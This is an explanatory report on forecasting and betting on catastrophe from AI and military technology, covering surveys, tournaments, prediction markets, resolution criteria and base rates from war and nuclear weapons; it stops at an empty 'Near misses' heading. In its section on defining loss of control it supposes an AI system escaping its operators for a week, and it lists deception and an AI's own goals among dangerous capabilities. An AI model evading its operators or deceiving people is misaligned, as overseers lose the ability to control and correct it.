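# Forecasting and betting on catastrophe from AI and military technology

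## Who forecasts catastrophe, and the ideas needed to follow them

Some people estimate the probability of events that would kill a large share of humanity, and a few of them bet money on it. This report covers such events caused by artificial intelligence (AI) or new military technology, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The forecasts differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included AI specialists and superforecasters, people whose measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments was among the highest. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median (middle) estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

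Nobody can check either figure soon, because the deadline, 2100, is more than seventy years away. If AI causes extinction before then, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about which figure is better, because the superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance of surviving AI and the specialists' figure implies 97%. A reader who finds the two figures equally credible today should raise their credence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only 50.7% if humanity is alive in 2100.

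The gap between the groups also depends on the event. In the forecasting tournaments, extinction means a human population below 5,000. A global catastrophe means the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median forecast for a global catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 2.13%, and the specialists' was 12%. The specialists' figure is less than six times the superforecasters', compared with nearly eight times for extinction. Other writers prefer the term existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI, which Hadshar lists for comparison, refers to that broader event and covers the period to 2120. Readers therefore need to know the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, before comparing two forecasts.

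### Four kinds of source

Of the forecasting methods, expert surveys reach the most people and require the least effort from each. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey on AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 published researchers gave predictions. Those who answered the question on the worst outcomes gave a median probability of 5% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10%, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. The question has no end date, so neither figure is directly comparable to a forecast for 2100.

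Panels of skilled forecasters are smaller, and their members spend longer on each question. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits superforecasters and subject experts and asks them for reasons as well as numbers. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records in competitions, publishes joint estimates on nuclear war and AI.

On public forecasting platforms, anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time. Metaculus, the main one for these subjects, awards points rather than money and combines its users' answers into a running community forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say these platforms react to news faster than annual surveys. They also find that the Metaculus community forecast has been accurate on questions that have closed, though most of those were short-term.

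In prediction markets, people trade on an outcome instead of stating its probability. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but only if they are still alive when the market settles.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median or community figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
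| AI specialists, 2022 (Hadshar) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users (Hadshar) | AI failure cuts the human population by more than 10% | 2100 | 3.99% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

Much of the public argument relies on individual people's estimates rather than on any of these sources. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. People in the field call a personal estimate like this a "p(doom)". A single estimate doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) calculates that the middle 90%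 of researchers' answers to AI Impacts in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the same question to 241 language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, with far less spread. Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models' answers were independent, since their training data probably included published expert polls, and it would be a mistake to count their agreement as new support for the human estimates.

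### The arithmetic of a forecast

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, or "1 to 1"; 3% is 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32; 0.38% is about 1 to 262. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Forecasters use odds because new evidence multiplies them. If a laboratory accident occurs that is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, someone who gave catastrophe a 50% chance moves from odds of 1 to odds of 3, which is 75%. Someone at 3% moves to 9 to 97, or 8.5%, and someone at 0.38% moves to about 1.1%. The last two people interpret the evidence the same way, but their probabilities still differ by a factor of more than seven.

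A hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The risk over many years comes from multiplying chances of survival. With a yearly hazard h, the chance of getting through one year is 1 - h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 - h)^T. The risk over the whole period is therefore

1 - (1 - h)^T.

A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.6% chance of catastrophe over ten years and 63% over a hundred. Adding the yearly figures would give 10% and 100%, so addition is roughly accurate only while the total is small. The formula can also convert a total risk into a constant yearly hazard. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 3% risk is equivalent to about 1 in 2,560 a year, and a 0.38% risk to about 1 in 20,500.

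The assumption of a constant yearly risk is weak. The AI specialists of 2022 gave medians of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, which imply a risk of roughly 0.0025% a year before 2030, 0.054% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.039% a year afterwards. These yearly figures are approximate because the medians for the three dates need not match any one person's view. Spreading the 3% evenly over the century would overstate these specialists' near-term risk by a factor of about fifteen. One way to avoid this problem is to ask about a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* includes experts' estimates of the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

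A yearly hazard usually comes from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases a forecaster accepts as comparable form the reference class, and choosing them can matter more than any later calculation. For example, a country that has started four wars in eighty years has a base rate of 5% a year. But if the question is about war with a nuclear-armed neighbour, and none of the four was against such an opponent, the count for that narrower class is zero in eighty years. Both counts are correct, and the forecaster has to judge, without a formula, how much a war against a weaker state reveals about a war against a stronger one.

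A conditional forecast is a probability given that some other event happens. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI under different assumptions about technical progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If those were the only two possibilities, a person who accepted both figures and gave rapid progress a 25% chance would have an overall forecast of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Someone who accepted the same figures but gave rapid progress a 75% chance would arrive at 8%. The two would disagree only about how fast AI will progress, but a reader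 who saw just their overall forecasts could think they disagreed about how dangerous it is. The fivefold gap between the panel's figures does not prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by that factor, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways too, such as how fiercely states compete.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 200 separate events a 10% chance each, about 20 of them should occur. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Tournament organisers therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known, and choose one that also rewards giving higher probabilities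 to events that happen than to events that don't.

Small probabilities make calibration hard to test. If the true risk of extinction were 3%, as the specialists estimated, the chance of seeing no extinction in a hundred independent worlds like ours would be 4.8%. If it were 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the chance would be 68%. Observing a hundred worlds would therefore help show which group was closer, but we can observe only one.

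Prediction markets usually trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 7 cents, a trader who believes the event has a 10% chance expects to gain 3 cents on average by buying, while one who believes it has a 4% chance expects to gain the same amount by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and the price at which they balance serves as the market's probability, here 7%. That reading assumes a prompt payout. If money elsewhere earns 4% a year, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so a ten-year contract on an event with an even chance would be worth about 34 cents, not 50, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Sarma and colleagues list this locking-up of money among the main weaknesses of markets on distant events.

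### Three difficulties

Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count, and forecasters of great wars have few. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while also saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to such claims altogether because a scientific claim must be open to proof or disproof, she said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Her objection is strong against a lone figure such as 10%, which no single outcome can refute, but weaker against a forecaster who also predicts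 many nearer events, because those predictions can be publicly proved wrong. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gives a good reason to write such figures down, though not to believe them, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people who debate policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and a written probability lets others see where they start from.

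Karger also concedes in the same interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the specialists' was 0.02%. Both round to zero, but the second is 200 times the first. Few people have practice at such distinctions, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds on probabilities below 1%. Careless answers can also badly distort averages when probabilities are this small. If one respondent in fifty writes "50%" without thinking, the group's average rises by about a percentage point, more than twice the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for 2100. Such errors matter because so many lives are at stake. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction corresponds to about 32 million expected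 deaths, and a 3% chance to about 249 million.

Extinction also removes everyone who could pay a winner or grade a forecast. A buyer of an extinction contract can never collect, so its price can stay near zero whatever traders believe. If forecasters are graded only in worlds where humanity survives, saying 0% always earns the best mark and an honest 3% is always penalised. A global catastrophe would leave most people alive, but the exchange, the bank or the tournament's organisers might not survive. Even without a disaster, forecasters wait decades to learn how they did on long-term questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. All 38 were short-term questions on matters such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks.

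## Defining the event so that a forecast can be settled

The resolution criteria for a forecast of catastrophe have to specify how much harm is required, over what period, what counts as caused by AI, who decides, and what happens if the facts stay secret.

### How much harm, and how fast

Researchers have set the threshold for a catastrophe anywhere from a few dozen deaths to the death of nearly everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel considered incidents with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and its 2024 survey asked nuclear specialists about ten million deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy and privacy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also covers permanent disempowerment,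 in which people survive but lose control of their future. It treats gradual disempowerment as a separate branch with its own probability.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Fewest deaths that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | None, if the losses are large enough |
| One million deaths, $100 billion or a comparable intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues | None |
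| Ten million deaths | Survey of nuclear specialists, 2024 | 10 million |
| More than a tenth of humanity within five years | Forecasting tournament, 2022 | About 830 million |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Nearly everyone |
| Permanent disempowerment | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | None |

The choice of threshold matters less when a forecast covers several. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Any event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the difference, 40%, is roughly the chance that the worst such event meets only the lower one. The figure is approximate because 141 people answered one question and 41 the other.

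A forecast of disempowerment is much harder to settle than a forecast of deaths. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's team recalls that they wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Toby Ord's, but struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. A judge in 2100 could see that life was terrible, but would need another forecast to decide whether it would stay that way.

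"Loss of control" over AI raises the same problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the definition in the International AI Safety Report requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not necessarily require this. If an AI system escaped its operators for a week before they shut it down, the episode could count as loss of control under the code's definition but not under the report's.

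The period includes both the deadline and the time within which the harm must add up. A disaster that killed 1.9% of the remaining population every year for thirty years would, ignoring births, kill about 44% of humanity. But it would kill only about 9% in any five-year stretch, so it would never meet the five-year test for a global catastrophe. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires the whole toll to fall within just three days, which excludes a slow epidemic.

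A longer deadline can also bring opponents closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two groups, the sceptics and the concerned, whose forecasts for an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. Their median forecasts for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%, respectively. Since both the harm and the period changed, it is unclear which change did more to narrow the gap.

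### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues' work shows how much a threshold can affect a headline number. They used the Delphi method, a survey in rounds in which people answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and collected first ratings in September 2025. They showed participants the spread of answers and the written comments in October and again in November. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds. People rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

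For each of 24 risks, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who expected substantial harm but could not rule out worse might put 50 points there, 30 on severe, 10 on catastrophic and 5 on each of the others. The researchers averaged the experts' points for "catastrophic" and reported the result as a probability. By this measure, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions specific to AI.

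The highest figure, 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), was for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own goals. The second highest, 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%), was for weapons and cyberattacks, which covers people using AI to make or use weapons, including autonomous ones. The intervals show roughly how far each average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of the true risk. Both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions.

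These numbers are higher than the chance the panel gave to a million deaths, because they also include other catastrophes. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the scale covered ten kinds of harm, and experts had to use the highest level reached by any of those harms. A million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did economic collapse, a power failure across several countries, a total surveillance state and a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

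If "catastrophic" is defined by several outcomes joined by "or", it is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Suppose an expert gives a 3% chance to a million deaths, 8% to a $100 billion loss and 5% to worldwide authoritarian rule. The chance of at least one is 8% if the other two could only happen alongside the loss, and 16% if no two could happen together. If the three are independent, it is 1 - (0.97 × 0.92 × 0.95), or about 15%, which is five times the chance the expert gives to a million deaths.

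The death and financial parts of these thresholds also differ greatly in size. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million. At that rate, the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, which is a hundred times lower than its threshold of a million deaths. The 2026 panel's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion. Fifty deaths would equal only $500 million, so its death threshold is 200 times lower than its financial one.

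The question also did not say that the loss had to come from a single disaster. One expert thought it would be hard, even with sensible precautions, to keep the cost of biased AI decisions in hiring, insurance and lending below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would add up to $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic on the study's scale without any single disaster.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this, warning that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture. They also warn that the levels may not be equally severe across harms, since authoritarian "lock in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but a $50 billion loss then fell outside every level. They describe the results as average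 beliefs, not tested frequencies, and note that a small change in the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The participants were specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

These caveats make the study better evidence of which risks specialists worry about than of how likely mass death is. Its figures also cannot be compared directly with the forecasting tournaments' estimates for 2030, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35%. In the tournaments, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and financial losses did not count in place of deaths.

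### What counts as caused by AI

Saeri and colleagues take some reassurance from forecasting platforms, whose estimates they say are broadly within a factor of ten of their own. They cite Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, the question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which stood at 25% in December 2024. But *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the question requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly. It excludes disasters that people order an AI to cause and those due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. The similar numbers offer little support because the Delphi study's weapons category consists of deliberate human use, most of which could never count towards the Metaculus question.

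In a harder case, a government at war has an AI model design a pathogen, its soldiers release it, and 900 million people die. Under the malfunction rule this is not an AI catastrophe, because the model did what the government wanted.

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which something counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The 2022 tournament applied this test to nuclear weapons and also required that they be substantially involved within the year before the event. In the pathogen case, AI passes the test if the government's scientists could not have made the pathogen without it, but not if they would have produced something equally deadly anyway, even though the soldiers released the AI's design. The war and the pathogen can also pass, so one disaster may have three causes.

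Manifold's three-day market instead requires AI to be the primary cause, meaning that it is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that no human checks and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. In the pathogen case, most judges would probably blame the government. Another Manifold market requires the AI to be directly involved in operations, for example by controlling a weapon or giving a specific go-ahead that people follow. Under that rule, the pathogen case might count if an AI had chosen when and where to release the pathogen.

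The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposes counting the human actions needed between an AI's output and the harm. The AI counts as directly responsible if that number is below a limit, which rises with the severity of the harm. If an AI's output led to 900 million deaths from a pathogen, but people had to make the pathogen, multiply it, load it into a weapon and release it, the AI would be directly responsible only if the limit for that many deaths were above four. The rule is workable if the question's author writes down the limits before anyone forecasts.

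Some harms have no such chain of actions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes damage from many interacting AI systems that nobody can trace to one of them, and indirect damage, such as political breakdown after AI causes mass unemployment. A but-for test can include both, but judges would have to agree on what would have happened without AI. It is still the best of these rules for forecasts meant to guide policy, because it depends on whether removing AI would have saved the victims. The malfunction rule is easier to apply but excludes most military uses.

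The author must also decide whether a disaster can belong to more than one category. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 4%, the chance of one involving an engineered pathogen is 3%, and the chance of one involving both is 2%. The chance of either is then 4% + 3% - 2% = 5%, but a reader who added the first two figures would get 7%. If the categories are exclusive, their chances can be added, but the author needs a rule for assigning mixed cases. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure, and in 2025 the community's answer was 28%. Without a rule for mixed cases, two forecasters could assign the same pathogen disaster to different categories.

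Separate disasters can cause double counting too. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out that two questions with a 2100 deadline would both resolve yes if a nuclear catastrophe happened in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. Samotsvety (2024) also estimated risks by cause, using overlapping categories, and put the risk from AI at 9.7%.

The risks on the Delphi study's list were designed not to overlap, but Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 - 0.9^18, or 85%. The researchers warn against this inference because they never asked for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated.

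### Who decides, and what if the facts stay secret

Manifold's operational market leaves borderline cases to the good-faith judgment of its creator or the site's moderators. The 2022 tournament provided for an expert panel if reasonable people disagreed about whether a nuclear catastrophe had occurred. Either arrangement can handle disputes over known facts, but military questions often depend on facts that governments hide.

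In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, put such questions to Metaculus's professional forecasters, who come from the most accurate 2% of its users (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, 2022). One was whether the United States or China would build a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, into its nuclear command systems by January 2028. The network had to be essential to a listed task, such as choosing targets or planning a missile's path, and use in war games did not count. Credible public reports had to confirm the network's use by January 2038.

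The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China. The forecasters nevertheless thought China more likely to take the step, since its government had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace. One forecaster's figures explain the reversal:

| | Chance of integration by 2028 | Chance it becomes public, if it happens | Chance the question settles as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
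| United States | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| China | 70% | 15% | 10.5% |

A reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the United States was more likely than China to have integrated a network. This forecaster would also not learn much from years without a report. If nothing had emerged about China by 2038, the probability that it had integrated a network by 2028 would be (0.70 × 0.85) / (1 - 0.105), or 66%, down only slightly from 70%. For the United States, it would fall from 60% to 49%.

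Secrecy affected other questions in the set. The forecasters gave an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 but generally thought the true chance was higher, because a test might never become public. The Arms Control Association, which counts nuclear tests, was to judge the evidence, but Metaculus could decide for itself if their criteria differed. Another question was whether Chinese troops would enter another country or cross a disputed line of control in fighting that killed at least five people. The forecasters wanted to use past clashes as a base rate but argued at length over the deadly 2020 fight between Indian and Chinese soldiers in the Galwan Valley, because public information did not establish which side of the line it happened on.

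A question's author can reduce such problems by stating what judges should assume when evidence is missing. For a question on whether China would abandon its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, the rules treated any Chinese first strike as deliberate, and therefore as a "yes", unless strong evidence showed otherwise.

These forecasts record what skilled people expected in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. As of October 2026, none of the questions can have settled as "no", because every forecast period runs into 2027 or to the start of 2028. Some could settle early as "yes", but China's share of influential AI papers in 2027 cannot be known yet. The median forecast for when the United States would deploy an armed uncrewed naval vessel was September 2025. That date has passed, but the question stays open until January 2028 unless public reports confirm a deployment. The nuclear command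 questions may not be settled until 2038.

### Judging a question

A reader can test a catastrophe question before relying on its forecast:

- Find the smallest event that would count, and check whether it could happen without any deaths.
- Look for both the deadline and the time within which the harm must add up.
- Check whether the event counts if a person ordered the AI to cause it, or would have caused it without AI.
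- Before adding forecasts together, make sure that one disaster cannot count twice and that two disasters cannot both occur.
- Find out who decides, on what evidence, and what the result is if that evidence never becomes public.
- Invent a disaster with mixed causes and ask two people to settle it from the written rules alone. If they disagree, forecasters are probably answering different questions too.

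## Base rates from war and nuclear weapons

No country has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Dividing attacks by years since then gives a yearly risk of zero, which is hard to believe while nine countries have the weapons. Scoblic and Rosenberg argue that a baseline is hard to build because nobody has fought a nuclear war. A forecaster can still estimate the risk from a record with no attacks, but only by first assuming something about how large the risk might have been.

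### Counting quiet years

The usual method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every year carries the same unknown risk of an attack, p, and that the forecaster, before looking at the record, considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely.

A thought experiment gives the result without calculus. Throw a marker at random onto a line one metre long, and let its distance from the left end be p. Then throw one ball at random for each year. A ball lands left of the marker with probability p, and a ball that does so represents a year with an attack. The 81 balls for August 1945 to August 2026 all landed to the right, so the marker is the leftmost of 82 objects. Next year brings an attack only if the next ball lands left of the marker, which would make it the leftmost of 83 objects. Since each of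 the 83 is equally likely to be leftmost, the chance is 1/83, or 1.2%. In general, after n years of which s had an attack, the risk for the next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The same picture works for longer periods. The 19 years from August 2026 to August 2045 add 19 balls, making 101 objects in all. At least one attack occurs if the leftmost object is one of the new balls, and the chance of that is 19/101, or 18.8%. A constant risk of 1/83 a year would give 20.6% over the same period. The rule gives a lower figure because each further year without an attack would reduce the estimated annual risk, to 1/84, then 1/85 and so on.

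The second assumption, called a uniform prior, is hard to defend. Someone who held it in August 1945 would have given a 50% chance of another attack within a year and a 98.8% chance of one by now. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on values of p close to 0 or 1. It replaces the formula with (s + ½) / (n + 1), so the next-year risk is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. The starting date matters too:

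| Record | Next year, uniform prior | Next 19 years, uniform prior | Next year, Jeffreys prior | Next 19 years, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 quiet years since August 1945 | 1.2% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| The same years, plus one year for the 1945 attacks | 2.4% | 33.9% | 1.8% | 26.9% |
| 34 quiet years since the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 | 2.8% | 35.2% | 1.4% | 19.8% |

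Starting the record in 1991 more than doubles the estimate, even though no attack happened in the years left out, because a shorter record gives the prior more influence and both priors start from a 50% risk. Including 1945 raises the estimate for a better reason, since an attack did happen that year. But Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and every likely target today either has them or has an ally that does. The first row is the most natural choice, and the gap between the estimates from its two priors is a fair measure of how much the estimate still depends on the prior after 81 years. Counting in months instead of years barely changes the result, with the uniform prior giving 19.0% by 2045.

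These are forecasts of any nuclear attack, including one with a single small weapon. To forecast ten million deaths, the forecaster has to multiply by the chance of escalation. If that chance is one in four, 18.8% becomes 4.7%. But the one in four is an assumption, and history offers no way to check it, because no country attacked with nuclear weapons has been able to retaliate with its own. If forecasters instead treat all outcomes as equally likely, the result depends on how they divide up the outcomes. A forecaster who lists two, "contained" and "not contained", gets a one-in-two chance of escalation and a final figure of 9.4%. Another might list five contained outcomes, from a single accident to a war confined to one country and its neighbours, and only one uncontained outcome, which gives a one-in-six chance and a final figure of 3.1%.

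*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, by James Scouras, describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as mostly intuition, ranging from zero to certainty. The arithmetic above narrows that range for a first attack, since 81 years without a nuclear attack are hard to reconcile with a risk of 10% a year, but it doesn't narrow the range for escalation.

### How the sizes of wars are distributed

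Conventional war offers a much longer record. In the middle of the twentieth century Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist, sorted deadly conflicts by their number of deaths in powers of ten. He found that each larger class was rarer than the one below by a roughly steady factor. Statisticians call this pattern a power law. Above some minimum size m, the chance that a war kills at least x people is

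(m / x)^a,

where a is the tail exponent. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated in 2018 that the exponent for wars between states from 1823 to 2003 was close to 0.5. Ten to the power 0.5 is 3.2, so a war ten times as deadly is only about three times rarer, and one a hundred times as deadly is ten times rarer.

With such a low exponent, the largest wars account for most of the deaths. If wars in one class kill ten times as many people as wars in the class below and happen a third as often, the larger class causes about three times as many deaths. The average death toll of past wars therefore probably underestimates the true average, because it leaves out the rare war that would have raised it most. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied conflicts from the past two thousand years and estimated that the true average was at least three times the recorded one, even after accounting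 for the limit that world population places on a war's death toll.

They also disputed the popular view that the absence of a great-power war since 1945 shows a lasting decline in war. Clauset reached a similar conclusion by simulating histories in which the underlying risk never changed. Peaceful stretches like the one since 1945 were not unusual in these simulations, and he calculated that the present one would have to last at least another century to be a statistically significant trend. The risk may still have fallen, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence, but too few large wars have occurred for the statistics to show it.

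In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a power law to estimate that any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War. That war killed about 80 million people, so a war ten times as deadly would roughly meet the threshold for a global catastrophe, a tenth of humanity killed. Such a war would be five times as deadly as Braumoeller's case and, with a power-law exponent of 0.5, about 2.2 times rarer, which gives a 0.22% chance per war. The risk by 2045 is then about 2.1% if a war between states starts every two years, or 0.85% if one starts every five years.

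That calculation extrapolates only one power of ten beyond the worst war on record, but it still assumes that the wars of the 1820s and the 2020s come from the same probability distribution. Machine guns, bombers and later nuclear weapons changed how many people a large war could kill.

### Extending the curve to extinction

Braumoeller's curve also gives a 3 in 10,000 chance that a war kills eight billion combatants, nearly everyone alive. The researcher Stephen Clare used this work to estimate the risk of an extinction-level war this century. He gave 35% credence to the view that the risk of war has stayed constant. Under that view, there is a war every two years, each with a 0.06% chance of causing extinction, which implies a risk of about 2.3% over the rest of the century. He gave the other 65% to the view that peace has become more durable, with a war every five years and a 0.03% chance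 of extinction in each, which implies a risk of about 0.5%. The weighted average is roughly 1%.

Vasco Grilo, an analyst who writes about catastrophic risk, objected in late 2023 that a power law cannot hold for wars of every size. Under a power law, a war that kills 800 million people is as likely to go on to kill eight billion as a war that kills eight billion is to go on to kill 80 billion. The latter is impossible because there aren't 80 billion people. At some point, the probability of larger wars must therefore fall faster than a power law predicts, and a forecaster who keeps extending the power law will overestimate the probability of the largest wars.

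Grilo calculated combatant deaths as a share of the world's population for each year from 1816 to 2014 and kept the worst tenth of the years. He fitted 111 types of curve to them and, assuming that as many civilians as combatants die, estimated the annual chance that war kills everyone. The median estimate from the hundred best-fitting curves was about 1 in 16 trillion. Clare's figure is equivalent to about 1 in 8,000 a year, which is two billion times higher.

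Almost all of that gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo used a power law alone, he got 0.0122% a year, almost exactly the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. How the curves are combined matters just as much. Taking the mean of the same hundred curves instead of the median gives 0.132% a year, about ten times higher than Clare's figure, because a few curves with fat tails dominate the mean. There is almost no basis in the data for choosing between the curves, since a tenth of 199 years is about 20 data points, and nearly any flexible curve will pass close to 20 points. In the worst of those years war killed about 0.3% of humanity, civilians included, so a curve has to extend more than 300 times beyond the record to reach extinction.

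Clare accepted that his estimate was too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. He found a risk of once in 16 trillion years absurd in a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, a war in Ukraine and states that want autonomous weapons. He also argued that new technology had shifted the whole distribution of wars, so the old data understate how destructive a war could now be. Grilo replied that his figure was only a starting point, which evidence about weapons could raise. He added that conflict deaths as a share of population show no clear trend over six centuries. Another participant asked whether the same method, applied to deaths from cars and factory machines, would "prove" that AI cannot cause extinction. Grilo agreed that it would be a mistake to class AI with cars and factory machines, but he thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars than those machines are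 to AI.

Grilo and Clare came closest to agreeing when Grilo restated their disagreement as a conditional forecast. On Grilo's fitted curves, a risk as high as Clare's required a 14.8% chance of extinction in any year in which war killed a tenth of humanity. Clare found this framing persuasive and suggested that his own estimate might be about ten times too high. Clauset, whom Grilo had consulted, said that a close fit of the kind Grilo measured does not show that a curve is right for such data, and that nobody should believe estimates so far into the tail.

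Clauset's position is the soundest of the three. The history of war can support a rough forecast for a conflict several times as deadly as the Second World War, but it does not support an extinction estimate of either 1% a century or one in trillions. To forecast extinction, a forecaster needs to explain how a war could kill the last survivors.

### Near misses

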